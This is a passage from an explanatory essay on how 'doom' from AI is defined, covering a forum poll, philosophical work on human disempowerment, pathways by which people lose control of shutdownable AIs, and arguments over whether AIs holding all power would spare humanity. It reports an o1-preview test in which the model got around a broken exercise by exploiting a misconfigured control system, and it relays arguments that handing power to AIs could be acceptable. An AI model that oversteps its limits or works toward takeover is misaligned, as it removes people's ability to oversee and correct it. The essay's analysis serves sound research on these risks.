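6. AGI causes a disaster that kills, say, 10% of humanity, and it takes control.
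7. AGI causes the same disaster but doesn't take control.
8. AGI takes control without bloodshed. It uses a surveillance state to prevent rival AGIs and human expansion into space, but people's welfare otherwise rises rapidly.
9. AGI does the same with a light touch instead of a surveillance state.
10. No group of people becomes worse off, and some people become very rich.
11. Every group becomes much better off, but inequality grows a lot.

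Twenty-one people answered, and about 80% of them, or 17, did not consider disempowerment to be doom. One respondent did draw the line at the ninth outcome, because it would greatly reduce the expected value of the long-term future. It's hard to imagine a much gentler AI takeover than that. (Pressman's list goes milder still, since its first layer only requires machines to become better company than people.)

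Denkenberger also asked for probabilities, assuming that someone builds AGI. Twelve people estimated the chance of a catastrophe with mass loss of life, and their median was 15%. The medians for disempowerment without mass deaths and for doom overall were also 15%, but only five to seven people answered each of those questions. Denkenberger explains the overall figure by saying that the median respondent didn't count disempowerment as doom. Counting it would have put doom at roughly 30%. This explanation is plausible, but with so few answers the matching medians could be a coincidence.

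The poll shows only that people who regularly discuss doom disagree about what the word covers. It can't show what people in general, or even most forum members, mean by it. The respondents chose to answer a post about doom that they came across in the last days of the year, and a few probably came from LessWrong. Even if they had been a random sample of forum members, 17 out of 21 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 60% to just over 90%.

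That disagreement also affects how much risk people say they would accept. Denkenberger asked at what P(doom) it becomes unacceptable to develop AGI, and the median answer was 1%. One respondent who answered 80% expected most of the doom to be fairly mild disempowerment, in which AI would still help to end poverty, factory farming and ageing.

### Were the questions confused?

One reader counted 25 question marks in what Denkenberger called a quick poll, and thought many of the questions were seriously confused. The reader asked whether any serious literature discusses the fifth outcome, in which AGI freezes everyone, and whether any decision depends on it. The reader also thought most of the middle outcomes were too unstable to happen. Denkenberger replied that the question was about what people consider doom, not what is likely. People on LessWrong had discussed preserving everyone this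 way, and it was on the list for completeness.

An unlikely scenario can still test a definition, as Denkenberger says. In the frozen world, everyone comes back and humanity regains its planet, but nobody has any say in what happens. Someone who calls this doom must be worried about something other than permanent loss of life.

The reader also objected to the question about acceptable risk because it seemed to amount to asking what percentage of the world's population one is willing to kill. Denkenberger pointed out that, on that reading, even a P(doom) of 0.01% means about a million expected deaths, and that one would have to weigh them against the lives AGI might save. But that reading assumes doom means extinction. If a person counts bloodless takeovers as doom, a P(doom) of 40% might involve hardly any deaths. The objection therefore depends on a definition that other respondents didn't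 share, which is a good reason to ask people how they define doom.

### Four scales in one list

Denkenberger warned that not everyone would agree with the order of the outcomes. The outcomes differ in at least four ways, and one that is mild in one respect can be severe in another.

| Outcome | Deaths | Who is in control | Welfare | Settling space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6. Disaster and takeover | 10% of humanity | AGI | Not stated | Not stated |
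| 7. Disaster only | 10% of humanity | People | Not stated | Not stated, presumably open |
| 8. Surveillance state | None | AGI | Rises rapidly, apart from the surveillance | Closed |
| 9. Light-touch rule | None | AGI | Rises rapidly | Closed |
| 11. Unequal wealth | None | People | Rises for every group | Open |

Most people would agree that the seventh outcome is milder than the sixth, because the same number of people die but humanity keeps control. Formally, outcome x is clearly milder than outcome y if

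$$x_i \ge y_i \text{ for every scale } i, \text{ and } x_i > y_i \text{ for at least one}$$

where a higher number means a better result on that scale. The ninth outcome is milder than the eighth by this rule. But the rule doesn't settle whether the seventh is milder than the eighth, since one has 800 million deaths and the other has a permanent loss of control.

Denkenberger's list ranks the 800 million deaths as worse, as most people probably would. A totalist could easily disagree, because world population would fall only to about its 2015 level and humanity could recover and still settle the galaxy, whereas under the surveillance state it never could. Ranking the two outcomes requires deciding how many deaths are as bad as losing control. Anyone who thinks the bloodless takeover is worse must accept that 800 million deaths would be better than humanity losing control. At the other extreme,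 someone who would never trade lives for control would have to prefer permanent AI rule to a single death. Most people's views lie somewhere in between, and few have had to work out exactly where.

Because the poll allows only one mark, it can't record some coherent views. A totalist might count the eighth and ninth outcomes as doom but not the seventh. If they mark the ninth, everything above it on the list also counts as doom, including the disaster from which humanity recovers.

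Denkenberger later edited the last two outcomes to say that people keep control of expansion into the universe. Without that condition, the eleventh outcome could have included a future in which every group on Earth grows richer while AIs take the rest of the universe. That would have made it hard to tell apart from the ninth.

### Power compared with what?

Most people already have very little power. A typical voter has never decided a national election, and nobody asks her whether her country should go to war or a company should train a larger AI model. If AIs quietly took over those decisions and her life went on as before, it's not obvious what she personally would have lost.

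The answer depends on what "power" means. Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, separated three things that people could lose. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, calls them domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement:

- **Domination** means that AIs have illegitimate power over people. Power over others isn't always illegitimate. A good basketball coach decides how the players train and where they play, but does so with their consent and for their benefit.
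- **Incapacitation** means that people lose the ability to build a good life for themselves, for instance because they can't get food and shelter or form friendships.
- **Disenfranchisement** means that humanity as a species loses the influence it would otherwise have had over how civilisation develops.

Under the light-touch rule in Denkenberger's ninth outcome, nobody is incapacitated, since people live better than before. Humanity is largely disenfranchised, because it can't settle space or build an AI to rival the one in charge. It is debatable whether humanity is also dominated. Bales discusses one view on which the ability to control people illegitimately is enough for domination, even if the ruler never uses it, and another on which power that benefits people doesn't dominate them. Bales himself thinks a ruler still dominates people if its power happens to benefit them but isn't used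 for their sake, and that we then have to weigh this harm against the benefits.

The woman who never decided an election might therefore lose nothing as an individual while humanity as a whole loses a great deal. Conversely, humanity isn't disenfranchised under a world tyrant, although nearly everyone is powerless, because Bales counts even a human dictator's whims as human influence over civilisation. If an AI then overthrew the tyrant and ruled kindly, humanity would lose its power, but only the tyrant would have had much power to lose. Bales notes that taking control from a cruel dictator is different from ending democratic control.

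The definition also compares people's influence with what they would "otherwise have", which could mean several things. A future in which people own the solar system and AIs own everything beyond it is an enormous gain compared with today, but an enormous loss compared with a future in which people settle the galaxy. If the alternative was a nuclear war that ended civilisation, even strict AI rule might leave people with more influence.

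Measuring the loss is no easier. One idea in *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* is to look at interfaces, since software in an AI-run economy may increasingly suit AIs instead of people. It would be a warning sign if people found it steadily harder to inspect a company's accounts or operate a power station without AI help. A reader of the post discussed testing human overseers with staged failures, and thought such tests would catch many problems but miss institutional ones, such as a manager who sees the warning but doesn't act on it for fear of liability. Both methods could reveal that people are losing practical control of particular systems, but not whether humanity could take back control of its future.

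### How much do people keep?

Bales describes a case in which humanity keeps most of Earth's resources and runs a flourishing society, while AIs use the rest of the Milky Way to build their own civilisation. Bales calls the people in this case largely disenfranchised, because they have no say in how civilisation develops at the broadest scale. But some might deny that this is disempowerment. Bales finds it hard to separate the choice of word from a value judgement, because the worse someone thinks the outcome is, the more natural it seems to call it disempowerment.

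The share that people keep could be far smaller or far larger than in this example. At the low end, AIs might store human minds on a few computers. Keeping Earth would give people much more than that, but Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the sun's light. The galaxy has at least 100 billion stars. If people kept a hundredth of its light, they would have more than 10^17 times as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches Earth, and AIs would still hold 99% of the galaxy. "Most of the resources go to AIs" therefore describes both a future where people keep a single planet and one where they keep at least a billion stars.

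People therefore can't learn what they most want to know from a percentage alone. Someone who wants a long and comfortable life needs to know the absolute amount, and a small fraction of a galaxy is plenty. A totalist needs to know the fraction and what happens to the rest. Someone who cares about humanity's standing among other beings may need to know whether AIs could take back people's share whenever they liked.

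### Judged when, and for whom?

*Levels of Doom* points out that "doom" is ambiguous about when to judge the outcome. For example, in Denkenberger's fourth outcome, the one with the bunker, nearly everyone is dead on the day Earth overheats. Thousands of years later there may be billions of people again, and someone who didn't know the history might think humanity had done rather well.

In a summary of the results, Denkenberger wrote that the list should have mentioned that disempowerment can be gradual, "even over millions or billions of years". The time frame makes a big difference to the probabilities. One respondent put the chance of disempowerment at 60% because they found it very hard to imagine that a vastly faster and more intelligent AI would still take direction from biological humans in the long run. Someone who thought only about the next fifty years could fully accept this argument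 and still give a much lower figure.

Whether people can reverse the outcome matters as much as when it happens. If people let an AI govern for ten years and could vote it out afterwards, few would call it doom. But after ten years of governing well, the AI may run the courts, the army and the vote count. People would still have the legal right to dismiss it, but they wouldn't know whether they could until they tried.

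A reader of *Levels of Doom* recalled an online poll about an even stranger case, in which everyone alive today has a happy life and dies of old age, but nobody has any more babies. A totalist would consider this nearly as bad as a massacre, but someone with a person-affecting view may see little wrong with it, apart from the sadness of those who wanted children. Some people would therefore find this form of extinction milder than a disaster that kills 10% of humanity and leaves the rest free, even though extinction looks like the clearest entry on Denkenberger's list.

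### Does losing power have to be a catastrophe?

In his influential argument about AI risk, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith starts with the premises that it becomes possible to build very capable AIs, that some misaligned ones seek power, and that this power-seeking grows until humanity is permanently disempowered. He then adds a separate premise that this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) also separates disempowerment from existential catastrophe in its version of the argument.

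Separating them makes it clear what people disagree about. The probability of catastrophe by this route is

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(\text{disempowerment}) \times P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{disempowerment})$$

Suppose two people both put the probability of permanent disempowerment at 20%. If one is 95% sure that it would be a catastrophe and the other only 25% sure, their probabilities of doom from disempowerment are 19% and 5%. Research into how AIs behave during training would not close that gap, because it comes from what the two people value and how they expect AIs to treat people afterwards.

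Carlsmith assumes that we want to avoid disempowerment "imposed" on us by AI systems we have lost control over, not that it is always good for humans to keep power. This restriction is useful because it leaves room for people to hand over power willingly and for good reasons. It works less well for a gradual loss of power, in which each company and government agrees to its own small step without anyone agreeing to the overall result, because it is debatable whether AIs have imposed anything in that case.

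Bales mostly sets aside whether disempowerment would be bad, but raises some considerations in the paper's notes. If AIs have moral status and vastly outnumber people, it might be just for them to have most of the influence once they exist, but it doesn't follow that people should create them. Whether disempowerment is bad may also depend on whether the AIs build a morally desirable civilisation in their part of the galaxy, and on whether morality is "insatiable", meaning that it requires vast resources to be used for good purposes whenever they are available. If morality is insatiable, a flourishing Earth can't make up for a wasted galaxy, though perhaps it can if there is a point at which enough good has been done.

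*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) concludes from Bales's analysis that many kinds of disempowerment could fall well short of an existential catastrophe. It also finds that a leading mathematical theorem about power-seeking uses none of Bales's three notions. The theorem defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, which an AI might want in order to benefit humanity. Proving that AIs tend to seek this kind of power would therefore not prove that people will be disempowered, let alone worse off.

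The milder the outcome that counts as doom, the easier it is to argue that it will happen. According to Bales, the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AIs to become extremely powerful, and the arguments for expecting this are speculative. If disempowerment is defined more broadly, the case for expecting it needs weaker assumptions, but the definition also includes more outcomes that may not be so bad. It is a mistake to use the broad definition to show that disempowerment is likely and then a narrow one, limited to the radical forms, to show that it is terrible.

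Matthew Barnett argued that *The Argument for Near-Term Human Disempowerment Through AI*, a paper by the philosopher Leonard Dung, merged two scenarios. He considered the first acceptable and more or less the default result of AI progress, and the second much worse but less likely. Showing that one of the two will happen doesn't show that the outcome will be bad.

### Losing power like the aristocracy

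Barnett has also argued that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view, comparing it to the aristocracy's loss of influence because of the industrial revolution. Few people now regret this. Individual aristocrats didn't necessarily become poorer, because the economy grew, and most other people became much better off.

AIs might similarly gain most of the power without making people worse off. Barnett expects people to trade with AIs even if the AIs have different goals, and to live off income from land, businesses and investments, much as retired people do today. The AIs' own interests may also matter morally. We think it's good when children grow up and pursue their own aims peacefully and lawfully, and Barnett sees no good reason to treat AIs differently just because their minds run on silicon.

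One forum reader asked what people could offer in trade if machines did almost everything better. Barnett answered that they could offer property, which doesn't require anyone to work. Another reader replied that if AIs were better at managing capital, they would eventually own all of it. An example with invented numbers shows how both could be right. Suppose people start with 90% of all wealth and earn 5% a year, while AIs start with 10% and earn 10%, and everyone reinvests everything. After about 146 years, people own 1% of the wealth and have lost nearly all their relative power, but they are about 1,240 times richer than at the start.

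That is a good result only if the money still buys what people need. People could have more money than before and still go hungry if AIs with 99% of the wealth outbid them for land, energy or food, as happens in the famine that Critch and Tsimerman describe.

Barnett expects the law to enforce the property rights, and argues that the rest of society could already easily kill any of us and take our belongings, but most people don't live in fear of this because the law protects them. A reader doubted that laws could bind superintelligent AIs, and asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system to keep humans out of their habitats. Barnett's comparison also has a weak point, because the people who run today's courts and police need the law's protection themselves, and states depend on their citizens' work and taxes, while AIs might not need that protection or people's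 work and taxes. The aristocrats' case isn't wholly reassuring either, since revolutions in France and Russia killed many of them.

These replies are mostly about whether people's protections would last. They don't refute Barnett's claim that peaceful disempowerment wouldn't be bad if those protections did last. To reject that claim, a critic has to argue that self-government has value of its own, that people would be losing a future they had a right to, or that the AIs' lives would be worth less than the human lives they displaced. Barnett's argument looks strongest if AIs are conscious and have good lives. If they have no experiences, they can't benefit from humans' loss of power the way ordinary people benefited from the aristocrats' decline.

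Some people would go further and call the transfer of power a success. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that aligned AI could handle difficult problems much better. Refusing to hand over control might then be a grave mistake. Letting AI decide could even increase people's effective control, meaning they would get more of what they want. Similarly, a client with a good lawyer may have more influence over a court case than one who insists on going without.

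This meaning of control differs from the one that worries most people. A client can dismiss a lawyer, and if humanity could likewise dismiss the AIs, it would still have the kind of power that matters for disempowerment, however many decisions it had delegated. Without that ability, it would be relying on the AIs to stay aligned, and if it was satisfied with their work, it would discover the problem only after they began serving other interests.

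### One forecast, three answers

The numbers in the next table are invented. They illustrate one person's complete forecast for 2100, divided into six outcomes that don't overlap.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| A. Everyone dies | 5% |
| B. A tenth of humanity dies and AIs take permanent control | 5% |
| C. A tenth of humanity dies but people keep control | 5% |
| D. Nobody dies, people live well, and AIs have permanent control | 25% |
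| E. People keep control and grow richer, but inequality rises sharply | 30% |
| F. People keep control and share the gains widely | 30% |

The same forecast gives this person a P(doom) of 5% if doom means extinction, 15% if it means any disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity, and 40% if it also includes permanent AI rule without deaths. Someone who cares only about permanent losses would count A, B and D but not C, and get 35%, which no single cut-off on this list gives.

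With the broadest definition, P(doom) can also stay the same when the outlook improves. Suppose a new safety method moves 4 of A's 5 percentage points to D, because AIs that would have killed everyone now let people live well. The chance of extinction falls from 5% to 1%, but the broad P(doom) stays at 40%. The narrow definition, which counts only extinction, can miss a change for the worse. If D rises from 25% to 55% at the expense of F, humanity becomes far more likely to lose control for good, but the narrow P(doom) doesn't change.

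Published estimates of doom don't all cover the same outcomes. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in August 2025, David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who used to lead a team at Anthropic, put the chance of doom by 2100 at 70–80%. Doom here means the destruction of much of what humanity values, and Duvenaud thinks people could lose control of the future even if every AI faithfully serves its operators. His forecast is very pessimistic, but it isn't a 70–80% chance that everyone dies. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential security gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. They might well disagree with Duvenaud, but the two numbers alone don't show by how much, because much of what humanity values could disappear without extinction or permanent disempowerment.

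### What a usable description has to state

A description of a mild doom outcome should be specific enough for people to estimate how likely the outcome is before they argue about whether it counts as doom. This invented example fills in the details that the verdicts above depend on.

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Date | The world as it stands in 2150 |
| Deaths | Fewer than one person in a thousand has died because of the change |
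| Whose power is lost | Humanity's as a whole, because no government, vote or alliance of people can overrule the AIs |
| How it was lost | People handed over decisions step by step, and nobody used force |
| Daily life | People are healthier and richer than in 2025 and choose their own friends and occupations |
| Resources | People own Earth, and AIs own everything else they can reach |
| Future people | Families can have as many children as Earth can support |
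| Permanence | The chance that people ever regain control is below 1% |
| The alternative | Without the change, people would probably have settled other star systems |
| What the AIs do with their share | They build a civilisation of conscious beings who enjoy their lives |

Changing any one row can reverse someone's verdict. If the AIs fill the galaxy with lifeless machinery, a totalist who had thought the outcome tolerable may consider it almost as bad as extinction, while someone who cares only about people on Earth has no reason to change their mind. If families can't have children, many more people will call the outcome doom, even though everyone alive is as comfortable as before. If people have an even chance of regaining control, the outcome may not count as permanent disempowerment.

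## Why has survival without power been studied less than extinction?

The idea that researchers neglect survival without power rests mostly on impressions, because nobody seems to have counted the works on it and compared them with the works on extinction. It looks right about how people would live if AIs held all the power, since few researchers have described that in any detail. But researchers have written much more since 2024 about how humanity might lose power, so the idea looks less and less accurate for that subject.

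### How humanity might lose power

Leonard Dung's *The Argument for Near-Term Human Disempowerment Through AI* sets out one of the most explicit cases. Dung counts extinction as one form of permanent disempowerment. The argument has five steps:

1. By 2100, people will be able to build AI that is capable of permanently disempowering humanity.
2. If they can build it, someone will, because it promises so much money and military strength.
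3. Some of this AI will be misaligned, because alignment is hard and many companies and states will each have to get it right the first time.
4. Some of the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity, because power helps with almost any goal.
5. If it tries, it will succeed.

The conclusion follows if all five steps are true, so the probability that they are all true is a minimum for the chance of disempowerment by 2100. Someone who gives each of the first four steps an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, and treats the fifth as certain gets 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The fifth is almost true by definition, because Dung calls an AI "capable" only if it would succeed whenever it tried. So most of the difficulty is in showing that people could build an AI that no government or rival AI could stop.

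That 41% would cover both extinction and survival. Dung discusses which is likelier in only one paragraph, near the end, and picks extinction. Dung argues that AIs could use the resources people need to live, that killing everyone would stop people from interfering, and that it is hard to think of a reason to keep people alive. After Matthew Barnett objected that the paper merged two scenarios, Dung agreed that the notion of disempowerment could have been clearer. Dung explained that it mainly meant perpetual oppression or extinction, neither of which describes a comfortable life under AI rule very well.

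Other work deals with gradual disempowerment, the subject of Jan Kulveit and colleagues' 2025 paper. GideonF (2025), in *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs*, asked how it could become permanent even if people knew how to build AIs that shut down when asked. This was a project at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Kulveit was one of the mentors. GideonF described eight pathways in three groups:

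- **The people who hold the off switch.** A few of them end up with all the power, or they give up the switch, perhaps because they come to believe that shutting down an AI is like killing it.
- **The AIs' alignment.** Someone eventually builds a power-seeking AI anyway, the law gives AIs a right not to be shut down, or a culture that AIs mostly create comes to favour disempowerment.
- **The system around them.** Society depends on AI so heavily that shutting it down would be a catastrophe, organisations that use the off switch lose out to those that don't, or people never manage to coordinate a shutdown.

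These are idealised stories, and GideonF posted them to collect criticism of an early draft. One reader, David Manheim, replied that disempowerment implies losing control that people have now, but that nobody had defined this control. Even today, a majority of citizens who wanted a company to switch off a data centre couldn't reliably force it to. Manheim thought that companies' power over the public had little to do with AI so far. David Krueger, another of the mentors, disagreed, though he saw gradual disempowerment largely as a continuation of historical trends. Krueger said that David Duvenaud would put more weight on what changes once people are redundant.

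### Life afterwards

GideonF's pathways all end when the loss of power becomes permanent, and there is much less work on what comes next. The closest thing to a count is in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from Apollo Research, an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI. The review covered 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Only 12 described the outcome concretely enough to estimate the damage. Eight of these were disasters that people could eventually contain, such as pandemics and blackouts, and four were extinction. None left people alive but permanently disempowered.

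This is weak evidence that nobody writes about such futures, because the team deliberately left out human disempowerment, citing its "uncertain nature". The team's method would have been hard to apply to disempowerment anyway, because it measures how bad an outcome is by its economic cost. The team put the cost of extinction at $543.5 trillion, the average of the world's total wealth and an older estimate. If AIs ruled the world and everybody got richer, the cost on this measure would be zero.

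Two of the four extinction scenarios come from arguments about disempowerment. One is Dung's, and counting it as extinction is fair because Dung expects extinction. The other is Joe Carlsmith's, but in the passage that Stix and colleagues quote, he calls extinction only "one salient route" to disempowering humans. The totals don't show that Carlsmith's argument also allows for survivors.

Searching for "loss of control" wouldn't produce a reliable count either. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that neither Kulveit's paper nor Bales's uses that label for its scenarios, and calls the whole discussion "diverse and divided".

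Some writers have considered life after humans lose power. Max Tegmark describes it briefly in his scenarios, and Bales cites the philosopher Robert Sparrow's argument that we should want to avoid living under AIs that could control us, even if they never do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats the permanent disempowerment of survivors as a separate outcome from extinction and the collapse of civilisation. It counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have no realistic way to regain what they have lost, and it proposes a scale of human agency from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence). But it doesn't specify exactly what an assessor would measure, so nobody can yet use the scale to compare two futures.

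Extinction hasn't had much careful study either. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) still found that researchers had described the pathways from loss of control to catastrophe only "in broad strokes".

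### Reasons for the gap

Nobody has surveyed researchers about why they chose their topics, so any explanation rests on what a few of them have written and what their arguments imply.

According to many influential arguments, an AI takeover would leave no survivors, so anyone who accepts them has little reason to study life under AI rule. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares argued that an AI truly indifferent to people would destroy all life that originated on Earth, and noted that others had often made the same point. Amadori and colleagues describe a similar view, in which nobody can change a superintelligence's goals once it has escaped control, and it eventually diverts the resources that people need. But in 2002 Nick Bostrom had already described a takeover that people might survive, so researchers could have taken up the idea. Soares's argument also depends on the AI being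 completely indifferent to people, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks that AIs would probably have at least a slight reason to spare them.

The definition of existential catastrophe may have discouraged people from separating extinction from survival without power, because it covers both. The survey question that Grace and colleagues used also covers both. The definition can't be the whole explanation, though, because Bostrom and Toby Ord used the same concept and still divided catastrophes into several kinds.

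Narrower definitions can leave out survival without power. The adversarial collaboration between sceptics and people worried about AI counted only extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. These thresholds are clear, but one forum user thought they covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes to expect from AI, because a typical takeover wouldn't shrink the economy or the population that far.

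The best-supported explanation is that extinction is easier to define, since researchers have given this reason themselves. Critch and Krueger chose it over other global catastrophes for its "relative concreteness, and agreeability". Their report discusses "human enfeeblement" and people losing their economic role, but as social conditions that make a disaster more likely. Stix and colleagues likewise suspect that extinction is prominent among their concrete scenarios partly because the loss it would cause is so easy to calculate. This is a good reason to study extinction first, but not to study it alone, because outcomes that are hard to define need more conceptual work.

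Some campaigners also limit their message to extinction because people agree that it is bad. *Levels of Doom* defends this on the grounds that many people consider disempowerment acceptable or unavoidable. David Denkenberger's small poll fits that view. But extinction is harder to prove than loss of control, and researchers needn't choose their topics by what works in a campaign.

Others think that survival without power wouldn't last long enough to matter. In the discussion of *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a reader said that researchers hadn't described the middle outcomes well because those outcomes are unstable, and *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* considers it unlikely that people would survive for long. Even if that's right, the period could still matter a great deal, because a century without power, though short for the species, would last many people's entire lives.

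Finally, nobody can describe life under AI rule without assuming a lot about what the AIs want. Bales ends with ten claims that bear on whether AIs would radically disempower people, including whether their goals are vast in scale and whether force would serve them better than trade. In Greenblatt's notes, AIs with a slight wish to keep people alive might preserve Earth, boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter, or scan people's brains into computers. People "survive" in all of these futures, but studying one would teach us little about the others. Still, predicting extinction also requires detailed assumptions about what AIs want. Dung has to assume that they would have no good reason to keep people.

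### Does the difference change any decision?

Greenblatt and John Clark Levin think the expected number of deaths in a takeover shouldn't affect most people's plans, and there is a good case for this. People who work on aligning AIs, or on catching them when they misbehave, are trying to prevent takeovers whether or not humans would survive them. A lower expected death toll also wouldn't change whether their safety tests work.

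The difference could matter more to a government deciding when to allow AGI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that building it now carries a 10% chance of a takeover, and that waiting ten years would cut this to 5%. About 60 million people die each year, and suppose that AGI would save a third of them. Waiting then costs 200 million lives. If a takeover kills a fraction f of the world's eight billion people, the expected number of deaths that waiting prevents is

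$$0.05 \times f \times 8\ \text{billion} = 400\ \text{million} \times f$$

If a takeover kills everyone, waiting prevents 400 million deaths and is clearly worth it. If a takeover kills a fifth of people, waiting prevents only 80 million deaths and causes more deaths than it prevents. At Greenblatt's estimate of 50%, waiting causes exactly as many deaths as it prevents.

This calculation counts only the lives of people alive around that time. A totalist would wait in every case, because halving the chance of a takeover protects so much of the cosmic endowment. Someone who values self-government for its own sake might also wait, even if nobody would die. The reader who objected to Denkenberger's questions would reject the calculation altogether, on the grounds that no one is entitled to gamble with other people's lives, whatever the benefits.

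The respondent in that poll who would accept an 80% P(doom) did rely on the difference, but still wanted developers to pause once they had AGI and reduce the risk before developing superintelligence. Another respondent, who rated disempowerment much more likely than a deadly catastrophe, called it "very important" to know whether disempowerment counts as doom.

How to prepare for a takeover also depends on whether people would survive it. Greenblatt points out that some measures could reduce deaths from failed takeover attempts even if they didn't stop AIs from taking over in the long run. For example, better defences against pandemics might save many people from an AI that released a virus to gain power. But if everyone would die soon afterwards anyway, such measures would only delay those deaths briefly.

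Deals with AIs are harder to judge. Greenblatt thinks AIs in a hurry to get what they want would be more willing to accept offers from people. Bales notes that trade may be less risky for an AI than force while people can still fight back, perhaps with help from other AIs. So it may be worth working out in advance what people could offer. A deal that prevents a takeover would be valuable even if takeovers always meant extinction. But a deal about how people would live after a takeover makes sense only if they could survive one and AIs would keep their word once nobody could force them to. Governments that relied on such a promise might also put less effort into keeping control.

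For gradual disempowerment, the difference could affect ordinary laws. A legislator who worries only about a violent takeover might see no harm in giving well-behaved AIs a right not to be shut down. In one of GideonF's pathways, that right helps make people's loss of power permanent. But *Reframing AI Loss of Control* suggests that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. If that's possible, the legislator could safely give up some off switches, but would first need to know which ones people could live well without.

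## Would AIs that held all power have reason to keep people alive?

AIs that held effectively all power would decide whether people lived, and they might not need human work or goodwill. Researchers disagree sharply about what such AIs would do, and they support their views with arguments and rough calculations.

### An AI that doesn't care

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares considered an AI that neither likes nor hates people. More energy would probably help it get more of whatever it wants, or get it sooner, and living things contain a lot of energy. Soares recalled, without checking, that burning a square metre of the living world yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight over the same area. An AI that used this energy to send out its spacecraft sooner might reach a few extra galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries them out of range.

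Asteroids and the Sun hold far more energy than forests do, but Soares pointed out that the AI can use all of them, along with anything else that yields more energy than it takes to collect. If the AI surrounds the Sun with solar collectors, Earth freezes even if the forests are never burned.

Soares gave another reason, unrelated to energy. People who have just built one superintelligence could build a second, which might be a real threat to the first. Soares thought it would be easier for the AI to take people apart than to watch them closely forever. Carl Shulman, another AI researcher, replied that the AI could give every person several superintelligent guards, which would use little energy compared with what people's bodies need anyway.

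### The price of Earth's sunlight

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky calculated what an AI would lose by letting Earth keep its sunlight. In his example, the AI builds a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors that surrounds the Sun and catches all its light.

By the time sunlight gets as far as Earth, it has spread over a sphere with a radius d of 150 million kilometres. Earth catches only what falls on a disc with Earth's own radius R, about 6,400 kilometres. Its share of the light is the area of the disc divided by the area of the sphere:

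$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi d^2} = \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{R}{d}\right)^2 \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-10}$$

That is 4.5 parts in ten billion. Yudkowsky compared it to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion fortune.

The same fraction shows that living things contain little fuel. Even if every square metre of Earth held as much living energy as Soares's figure suggests, all life would hold only about as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun in ten days. The Sun emits that much in 0.0004 seconds. Burning the forests might help an AI in its first weeks, but it would hardly matter to one that already captured the Sun's output.

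A single hole in the shell isn't quite enough, because Earth moves. The hole would have to travel round the shell once a year to stay between Earth and the Sun. If the collectors can't move aside, the AI has to leave a whole ring clear, as wide as Earth and as long as Earth's orbit. The ring's share of the sphere is

$$\frac{2\pi d \times 2R}{4\pi d^2} = \frac{R}{d} \approx 4 \times 10^{-5}$$

or about 4 parts in 100,000. That is almost 100,000 times as much as the single hole, and would cost Arnault about $7 million.

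Both figures treat the Sun as a point, but it is about 109 times as wide as Earth. A shell at Mercury's distance would need a hole about 850,000 kilometres across to leave Earth in full daylight, and a fixed ring-shaped gap of that width would take up 0.7% of the shell. The AI could recover most of this loss by placing more collectors further out to catch the light that misses Earth.

Yudkowsky's comparison is meant only to answer the argument that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. He points out that Arnault could easily spend $77 on something "if he wanted to", but that being rich doesn't make him want to. This is correct, and it refutes the argument. But it also means that an AI that did want people to live could keep them alive with very little of its resources. Yudkowsky calculates that human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts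 for everyone, which is a tiny part even of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

### Could people pay for it?

People might hope to buy their sunlight by trading with the AI. Economists have long known that trade can help both sides even if one is better at everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours to make either batch. If each country makes 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, each country gets the same amount of food, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

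This result assumes that Sylvania's workers continue to exist, and it doesn't compare trading with Sylvania to taking its land. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was often no longer worth the hay they ate, and the horses still around mostly have owners who like them. People would be in a similar position, because they could trade for Earth's sunlight only if they used it to make something the AI valued more than what it could make with the same light. Soares adds that an AI would stop trading with people once it could turn their atoms into a better trading partner.

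Yudkowsky argues that even if one AI were content with less than the whole Sun, companies wouldn't stop there. If an AI escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would call it a failure and build a more ambitious one. Training on hard problems also rewards persistence. When OpenAI tested its o1-preview model in 2024, the program the model was supposed to attack in one hacking exercise failed to start. The model found a badly configured control system, started a new copy of the program and had it print the secret.

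That example shows that one model was persistent in one test, which is weak evidence that an AI would want the whole Sun. The point about companies is stronger, because one ambitious AI would be enough to enclose the Sun unless the others stopped it.

### What would killing everyone gain?

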